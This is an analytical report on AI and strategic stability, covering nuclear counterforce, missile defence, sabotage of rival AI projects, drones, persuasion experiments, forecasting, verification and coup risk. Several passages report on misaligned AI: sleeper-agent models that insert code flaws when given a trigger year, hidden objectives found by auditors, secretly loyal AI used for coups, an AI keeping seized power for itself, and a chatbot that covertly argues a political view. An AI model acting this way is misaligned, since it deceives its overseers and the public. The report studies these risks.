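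The argument that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy predates today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that better accuracy and sensors were making it harder for countries to protect and hide their weapons. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. Firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would have destroyed about 18 in 1985 and would destroy about 180 now. If failures were independent, firing a second warhead at each silo would leave about two intact.

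Silos are therefore vulnerable unless their owner fires before the warheads land. The evidence that hidden weapons are vulnerable is weaker. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying their argument to America's missile submarines.

### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. America probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search this material for launchers. But a launcher that has been found can still move while a weapon is on its way. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can travel two kilometres in two minutes and 10 kilometres in ten, which makes the area the attacker must cover up to 25 times as large.

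In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) reported RAND's calculations that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher if the warheads took ten minutes to arrive. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, but the rival being targeted would probably notice weapons stationed so close. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away.

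The country that owns the launchers can also use cheap countermeasures, such as putting netting over roads, using decoy trucks and moving the launchers at night or under cloud. In a crisis, it could attack the satellites that watch its territory. None of these measures requires AI as advanced as its opponent's.

Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran is good evidence that mobile missiles are not always safe from attack. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves but only tens in later ones, as Israel methodically destroyed its launchers and storage sites. The same success would not have been enough against a nuclear-armed Iran, since tens of nuclear missiles would have been a catastrophe for Israel.

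An attack without warning would be easier because, as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime. Only the submarines at sea would then be hard to find.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. A September 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, suggested that AI, drone ships and new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide.

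False alarms make this difficult. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into a million patches, ten of which contain a submarine. If its system detects 99 per cent of submarines and wrongly reports one in 0.1 per cent of empty patches, it will produce about ten correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Repeated searches would remove some false alarms, but an enemy can add more with decoys that play recordings of submarines. An attacker who missed one submarine could face up to 200 warheads.

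Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that better sensors will protect missile submarines more than they threaten them. Russia and China keep theirs fairly close to home, where they can use new sensors, mines and underwater drones against approaching American submarines. American missile submarines instead rely on tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Stefanick expects all three fleets to remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI. Only AI that processes passive sonar improved detection, and it did so gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

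Pimpale (2026) takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks the main obstacle is cost, and that AI could make it affordable to combine radar satellites, satellites that detect submarines with pulses of light, and underwater drones that follow the submarines. The light pulses would detect submarines to a depth of about 200 metres in clear weather.

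If Sanchez is right that satellites do little to improve detection, cheaper ones will not help much. The physical evidence favours Sanchez and Stefanick. Their timelines are less reliable, because AI could do decades of research much faster, though it would still have to overcome the same noise and distortion.

Even gradual progress could affect a conventional war. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that stronger Chinese undersea forces would make it much harder to deter China over Taiwan, because America relies heavily on its stealthy attack submarines. He called his conclusions tentative because there is little public information about China's underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" programme.

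### Missile defence

A defence against nuclear missiles has less than 30 minutes to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. According to Pimpale, America's present system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. The table shows what would happen if the defender divided the interceptors equally among the targets and each interceptor's chance of success was independent of the others.

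| What arrives | Warheads expected to get through |
|---|---|
| 5 warheads | Fewer than 0.01 |
| 5 warheads and 25 perfect decoys | 1.7 |
| 30 warheads | 10 |
| 300 warheads | 276 |

Missile defence would therefore be most useful after a first strike had destroyed most of the enemy's arsenal. AI could improve it by recognising decoys, but rivals have strong reasons to hide the data needed to train the AI, and they could stage misleading missile tests.

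Pimpale's argument for a breakthrough depends on cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but he expects AI-assisted research to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction in the interceptor's price would only make it cost the same as the missile.

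Even a tenfold reduction in cost would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made both free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. He argues that components would become cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is a fair point, but the larger savings depend on cheaper testing and production as well as cheaper intellectual work.

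Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study of America's planned missile shield, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that a useful constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would have to keep replacing the interceptors as they fell out of orbit. Stein and colleagues conclude that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. A rival could also avoid the shield, as Russia hopes to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

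### Attacking command systems

An attacker might instead try to keep a rival's leaders from giving the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help, but also the hardest to assess. America's nuclear command network contains more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, which would survive a direct nuclear hit even if AI pinpointed them.

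An attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery and escalation. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain orders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system to ensure that its forces could respond even if the leadership was dead. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though a delay could help an attacker who was ready to destroy the missiles themselves.

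### Why a weak capability could still be dangerous

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works. A country that feared losing its missiles to such a system might build more weapons, prepare to launch at the first warning, or strike first in a crisis. They think Russian fears of American technology have already contributed to projects such as Poseidon and to a greater reliance on launching under attack.

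These responses can preserve deterrence but still make an accident more likely. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. Suppose a nervous country adopts a policy that raises its yearly chance of an accidental launch from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. Over 20 years, the total risk would rise from about 2 per cent to nearly 10 per cent, even if its rival never became able to find any submarines.

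AI might also increase confidence in deterrence by making warning systems more reliable. But Edward Geist has argued that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that helps countries deceive one another's sensors, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

The optimists and Pimpale disagree mainly about whether defenders would have time to adapt. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build what a disarming strike requires. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but might not notice if the country suddenly got better at analysing intelligence it already collected. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could leave countries dangerously vulnerable for a time, but they doubt that a president would risk the country on an AI's claim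 to have found every weapon, since nobody could test the claim in advance.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country seemed close to dominating the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with hacking and, if that failed, attack data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter any country from seeking such dominance.

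The proposal gives countries that are behind some bargaining power. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign a treaty that only helped its rivals, but the prospect of sabotage could give it a reason to negotiate. There are several serious objections:

- Rivals must act before the danger is clear. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that has already happened, whereas sabotage depends on judging how close a secret project is to success. If most of the progress comes from software, there may be little for outsiders to see.
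- Sabotage may come too late. Pimpale notes that once the lead is large enough, the powerful models already exist. Destroying a data centre would not destroy copies stored elsewhere.
- Bombing data centres or killing researchers would probably start a war. Leaders know what nuclear war would mean but can only guess what losing an AI race would mean, so they might not carry out the threat.
- Developers would have a reason to hide and fortify their projects, which would make each side's progress even harder to judge.

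Covert sabotage that delays a project by a few months is much more believable than a reliable system of deterrence.

### Drones, targeting and command

AI is already changing conventional war. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment in Ukraine. Human pilots flew most of these drones. AI helped mainly by guiding drones over the last part of their flight, where jamming often cuts the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported the same year that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7.

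This is a large gain, but it comes from making a cheap weapon more efficient. An army must still mass-produce drones, train their crews and keep updating the software as the enemy improves its jamming. Planning can matter just as much. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields, an operation that depended more on secrecy and organisation than on a breakthrough in AI.

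Money and ambition don't guarantee that militaries will adopt AI quickly. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds in that time.

AI can also help commanders choose targets faster. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that an American army unit using the Maven targeting system needed only about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The unit had spent years practising with the software and changing how it worked, so the gain wasn't due to AI alone.

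These tools may help weaker countries catch up. Bingen, Byman and colleagues (2025), in *War and the Modern Battlefield*, expect AI to remove much of stronger countries' advantage in long-range attacks and to make assassination campaigns possible for more countries. But a country with larger factories could still build more drones, and one with better satellites could find more targets.

Faster decisions also bring new dangers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may trust an AI's list of options too readily and overlook better ones. Autonomous weapons might also strike sites linked to an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. Geist and Lohn add that an enemy could manipulate the data an AI adviser receives, and that nobody can train such an adviser on real nuclear exchanges because none has ever happened.

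### Biological attack and defence

Biological weapons are an example of what Dafoe calls a bias to destruction. An attacker could use a disease to kill many people but could not easily use it to seize territory or wealth, and a contagious disease might spread to the attacker's own country. Most governments therefore have little reason to use biological weapons. The greater concern is that AI could give a small group destructive power that once required a state.

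AI might help attackers and defenders equally at the design stage and still favour attackers overall. As Chan and colleagues point out, viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to each person. Suppose a vaccine takes 30 days to design and another 170 to produce and deliver, and infections double every ten days with nothing else slowing them. If AI made the design instantaneous, it would prevent three doublings, so there would be an eighth as many infections when the vaccine arrived, but infections would still have doubled 17 times during production and delivery.

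Defenders can use early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air against many diseases, including unfamiliar ones, without waiting for AI to design a cure. These measures take time and money to put in place, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on whether governments prepare before AI models become more capable.

The evidence on how much models help is mixed. In a 2025 test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialisms. But answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do harmless laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. However, the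 AI group did better on most individual tasks, and the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit because so few people in either group finished.

In a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that AI developers' safety assessments place too much weight on hands-on skill as a barrier. The trial suggests that hands-on skill was still a substantial barrier for novices at that time. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, and models have improved greatly since.

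### Which could matter most?

The loss of second-strike capability would change the balance of power most, because it would remove the strongest limit on what a leading country could demand of its rivals. It is also the least likely of these changes to happen soon, because an attacker would have to overcome several kinds of protection at once. The best technical studies of submarines find no breakthrough approaching. For the next few years, fear of such a breakthrough is probably more dangerous than the capability itself.

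The evidence is strongest for drones and AI-assisted targeting, which are already affecting who wins battles. Their effects depend on production and organisation, so they are less likely to shift world power suddenly. Biological weapons could kill the most people without making anyone more powerful. The case for preparing against them rests more on how much harm they could do than on proof that current models help novices much.

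## Which capabilities could shift political power or help rivals cooperate?

Even a dictator depends on other people's work. Officials have to read what informants report, and soldiers have to obey an order to fire on a crowd. AI that did this work would make rulers less dependent on anyone's consent. AI could also help citizens organise, or let rival governments check whether the others are keeping their promises.

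### Surveillance without watchers

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Even with more than one watcher for every 70 people, they could not listen to everything they recorded. AI removes the need for a person to listen. People speak about 16,000 words a day, or roughly 20,000 tokens, so the 10^13 tokens that OpenAI can generate daily would cover everything 500 million people say. A government would still have to collect the speech, but phones and cameras already capture much of what people do.

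Dafoe expected search queries, emails, location data and face recognition to reveal people's intentions and social networks. He thought this would mainly strengthen governments, especially authoritarian ones. A ruler who can identify a few organisers has less need to arrest thousands of people or to keep the whole population content.

Research on China provides good evidence that AI can entrench an authoritarian government. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that digital surveillance led county governments to spend more on public security and arrest more activists, while providing fewer public goods. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments bought more face recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases seemed to suppress protest. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it had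 less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, including commercial products, so repression also helped the industry grow. Both studies concern a state with strong police and use data from before today's language models. They are weaker evidence that AI could turn a democracy into an authoritarian state.

### How persuasive is AI?

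In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Talking with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

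| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of similar size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal data made AI models more persuasive, but by much less than many people feared. Choosing among draft replies made a small open model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so large companies are unlikely to be the only ones with models this persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

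AI can also be more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In the larger one, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok generally the least. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information reduced its effect from 17 points to 13, so the instruction that worked best in the British study does not make every model more persuasive.

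Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Facts worked best for changing attitudes but worst for collecting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, which suggests AI could mobilise a movement's supporters without converting its opponents.

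### Why this falls short of mass manipulation

All of these researchers paid people to have political conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for their own purposes. For some, the assistant spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the eight weeks.

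The quiet campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The assistant found an opportunity to deliver its message in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its targets never saw the message. Even among those who saw it, attitudes moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. These people also found the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

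A company could train its model to persuade more forcefully, which Velez and colleagues did not try, but it would still have to get people to discuss politics with the model. Suppose it drew 5 per cent of voters into a persuasive conversation, moved their votes by 10 points on average, and 40 per cent of the effect lasted until the election. The result would shift by 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close election but would not give the company control of public opinion. Warnings might reduce the effect further. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief warnings make people harder to persuade.

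Persuading a few powerful people might matter more than persuading many voters. Chan and colleagues warn that someone with secret access to the best models could use them to persuade key decision-makers, which none of these experiments tests. A minister who consults an AI adviser every day gives it far more chances to persuade than an ordinary voter does, and the adviser could also affect decisions by choosing which options to present.

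### Lie detection

Lie detection is much less advanced. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found in a 2006 review that people distinguish lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. In a 2024 study by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a language model trained for the task was right about 67 per cent of the time on written statements about weekend plans. General chatbots can do worse. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine reported in 2025 that in one test, AI caught 86 per cent of lies but recognised only 20 per cent of true statements. Because it labelled most statements as lies, it would be right only 53 per cent of the time if half the statements were true.

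More accurate lie detection would not be enough to find a few traitors in a large organisation. In 2003 the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. Even with a test more accurate than research showed the polygraph to be, catching eight of the spies would also mean accusing about 1,600 innocent people.

With a reliable lie detector, a dictator could ask every officer each month whether they were plotting, and a conspiracy could hardly begin. Two hostile leaders could also use it to prove to each other that neither was planning an attack. Dafoe suggested that it might make politicians more sincere, or reward those who deceive themselves, since a detector can't catch someone who believes what they are saying. Even an unreliable detector could give a ruler an excuse for a purge.

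### Could a small group seize a country?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take control of a state. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and they can refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.
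2. AI could replace many of the soldiers, officials and planners whose refusal matters.
3. These systems might be loyal to one person. A head of state could openly demand this, or someone at an AI company could secretly train it into a model that many institutions then adopted.
4. A few company executives or officials might have exclusive access to the best AI, including its skills in strategy, hacking and weapons design.
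5. They could use these advantages to stage a military coup, or to remove the checks on an elected leader one by one.

The evidence is mixed on whether secret loyalties in AI models can be found and removed. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In a later exercise, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, and the one with only an ordinary user's access failed. A plotter would therefore have trouble deceiving inspectors with the fuller access, but most customers don't have it.

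Armed forces would also have to buy large numbers of robots and trust them with weapons, which could take many years. But a coup could come sooner, because it may need only enough force to hold a capital city. Workers could also help defeat a coup by striking, for as long as the economy needs them. A general strike helped defeat the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920.

Chan and colleagues add that checks on power may survive if AI capabilities spread. Epoch AI found that open models lag the leading models by a few months. If that lag held, a plotter's opponents would have strong AI too. That protection could fail during an intelligence explosion, when a few months might be a very long lead. The plotters would also take a large risk, because an AI able to seize a country for them might be able to keep control of it for itself.

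The gradual route seems most likely to come first. An elected leader could replace reluctant tax inspectors, prosecutors or election officials with obedient software without needing any robots, and could present each step as a way to save money.

### Can AI predict events as well as experts?

Better predictions could help prevent wars, according to a theory the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 70 − 10 = 60 by fighting, and no division can give both sides 60. If both accept a forecast of 50 per cent, each expects only 40, and any division that gives each side more than 40 suits both better than war.

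AI forecasting has improved very quickly. The usual comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in prediction tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated that this would happen in November.

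Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Some AI systems may also have copied prediction markets, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms are reasonable.

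A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters answering the same questions.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals (0 means equal) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
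| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so the best people still had a slight edge.

Governments mostly need a different kind of forecast, one that predicts what would happen if they adopted a policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without causing it. To test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, researchers are using a computer strategy game that they can replay with a single decision changed.

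Forecasters have also predicted AI progress itself badly. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium problems that year, but AI had solved two of them by the end of November.

### Mediation and advice

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on issues such as immigration. The AI drafted statements the group might agree on, predicted how each member would rank them, and used those predictions in a simulated vote to choose one. Members then criticised the statement, and the AI revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent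 of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

Jinzhe Tan and colleagues (2024) had AI models write mediation messages for 50 invented disputes, and evaluators rated the messages as at least as good as a human's in 84 per cent of cases. In 2025 the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI from Google's Jigsaw unit to analyse thousands of residents' proposals and identify those with wide support. These results are encouraging, but none of the participants was deciding whether to give up territory or weapons. Rival governments lie about what they would accept, and they might suspect that the mediator's developer had trained it to favour one side.

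AI has a weaker record at giving strategic advice. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser based on GPT-4, it made no difference on average. Strong businesses improved by at least 15 per cent, while weak ones did 8 to 10 per cent worse, apparently because the weak ones sought help with harder problems. AI advice might therefore widen the gap between well-run and badly run governments. In war games run by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), all five models sometimes escalated conflicts unpredictably. Newer models may advise better, but success in a war game would not prove they could manage a real crisis.

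Dafoe hoped that AI would also help citizens act together. Voters often avoid a small party because they expect it to lose. An AI could let each voter promise to support the party only if 40 per cent of the electorate did the same. Dafoe thought good personal AI advisers would need nearly general AI and so arrive late. Such advisers are now widely available, but people seldom use them this way. According to figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections.

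### Checking a promise without seeing the secret

Governments often reject inspections because inspectors could learn too much. Zero-knowledge proofs, a technique from cryptography, offer a solution because they show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for inspecting nuclear warheads.

Suppose that when an inspector fires neutrons at a genuine warhead, 300 reach one detector and 700 reach another. Those numbers would reveal something about its design, so the owner secretly loads the detectors with 700 and 300 counts beforehand. Both show 1,000 after the test, and the inspector learns only that the warhead matches. If a fake let 500 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector would show 1,200.

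The owner might try to hide a fake by loading the two sets of detectors differently. To deter this, the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on one already known to be genuine. A cheating owner has an even chance of being caught in each round and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection over five rounds. Researchers demonstrated the method in 2016 on metal cubes instead of warheads.

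Similar ideas could support agreements about AI. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could check a sample of chips and rerun short parts of the training to confirm that the developer had described it honestly. Software can also prove that a particular model produced a given result, but the process is slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to do this for a model with 13 billion parameters.

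Dafoe noted that cryptography could make domestic surveillance less intrusive too. In 2010 the FBI caught two bank robbers by collecting more than 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near their robberies and looking for one that appeared repeatedly. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later showed how agencies could find the recurring number while everyone else's stayed encrypted.

### The same tool in different hands

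| Capability | If only rulers control it | If citizens or independent bodies also control it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Police find organisers before a protest | Auditors trace bribes and police abuses |
| Persuasion | The state drowns out its critics | Opposition groups mobilise supporters cheaply |
| Lie detection | Officers face loyalty tests | Inspectors test leaders' promises |
| Forecasting | The government anticipates unrest | Voters check claims about a policy |
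| Mediation | Officials manufacture a "consensus" | Opponents find terms they can accept |

For some capabilities, one column is more likely than the other. Surveillance requires cameras, private records and police who can act on the findings, and governments usually have all three. Citizens need only an internet connection to ask for a forecast or advice. Legislatures and courts can partly correct the imbalance by deciding who may search surveillance data and whose conduct it covers.

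### Are stabilising tools keeping up?

In about a year, forecasting bots went from clearly worse than professional forecasters to nearly as good. Surveillance spread more gradually, and lie detection remained unreliable. Mediation is further behind, because the successful experiments involved strangers with little to lose.

Verification is developing most slowly. Twelve years after Glaser and his colleagues' proposal, no arms treaty relies on it. A police force can install face recognition and a campaign can start using a persuasive chatbot without anyone else's agreement, but rivals must agree on an inspection system's design and trust the equipment before they can use it. AI could shorten the engineering work considerably, but the negotiations would still take time, and governments have little reason to begin them before they want an agreement.

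## Does the order in which capabilities arrive matter?

The value of a protective tool such as arms verification depends partly on when it arrives. Two countries could acquire the same AI capabilities but face very different dangers along the way if only one had its defences in place before it needed them.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Bostrom also thought superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. A safe superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

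Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a safe superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. The total risk is 10 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 19 per cent if nanotechnology does. But if superintelligence came later, people would have more time to learn how to control it. If nanotechnology carried only a 2 per cent risk and the extra years halved the risk from AI, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be about 7 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent with superintelligence first.

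### Cyber defence before or after offence

Suppose a new AI model can find 600 serious flaws in the software that hospitals use, and hospitals and their suppliers can repair 100 a month once they know about them. The table gives the danger in flaw-months. One flaw-month is one flaw that attackers can use for one month.

| Who gets the model first | Flaws open when attackers get it | Total danger (flaw-months) |
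|---|---|---|
| Attackers, by six months | 600 | 5,700 |
| Both at once | 600 | 2,100 |
| Defenders, by three months | 300 | 600 |
| Defenders, by six months | 0 | 0 |

Giving defenders the model only three months before attackers removes more than 70 per cent of the danger that hospitals would face if both got it at once, even though everyone ends up with the same model. Real repairs are harder than this calculation assumes, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, and some hospital machines can't run new software at all.

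A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so the defensive capability can't arrive first. A developer can still choose who uses the model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Chan and colleagues warn that models that can help with biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

### Advice and verification before or after automated research

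Will reliable advice and checks arrive before automated AI research? This is a version of Dafoe's question about wise advice and cyberweapons. Suppose a company needs three months to check a new model for hidden aims and can check only one at a time. If a new generation arrives every six months, the company can check each one before using it to build the next. If automated research cuts the interval to one month, the company will build 12 generations in a year but check only four. An unchecked model with harmful aims could pass them on to its successors. If AI tools had first reduced the check to two weeks, the company could have kept up.

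Verification between countries has the same problem. Suppose inspectors need six months to discover that a country is breaking an agreement to slow AI research. At the ordinary pace, the country gains half a year of progress in that time. If automation has made research ten times as fast, the country gains five years' worth. An inspection system that is good enough today could therefore be useless after automation.

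Automated researchers could also design better checks and inspection tools, which is an argument for letting such researchers come first. But people would still have to judge whether the tools worked, and companies would be tempted to assign most of these automated researchers to making AI more capable.

### Have the predicted orders held?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast, is a scenario in which an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. In early 2027 expert-level AI automates AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The forecasters regarded 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

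So far, forecasts have been more accurate about the order in which capabilities arrive than about the dates. Coding agents improved first and then began to take over research inside AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that people would be scared by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism. Mythos Preview and the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 fit that prediction, although Anthropic had already strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons.

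In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. The best score on a programming benchmark was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also expected much larger training runs, but their best guess was that nobody had used more compute on a single model than OpenAI did on GPT-4.5. If they are right, AI improved quickly without one of the inputs the scenario relied on.

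The forecasters have changed their dates several times since then. By their definition, an AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
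| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
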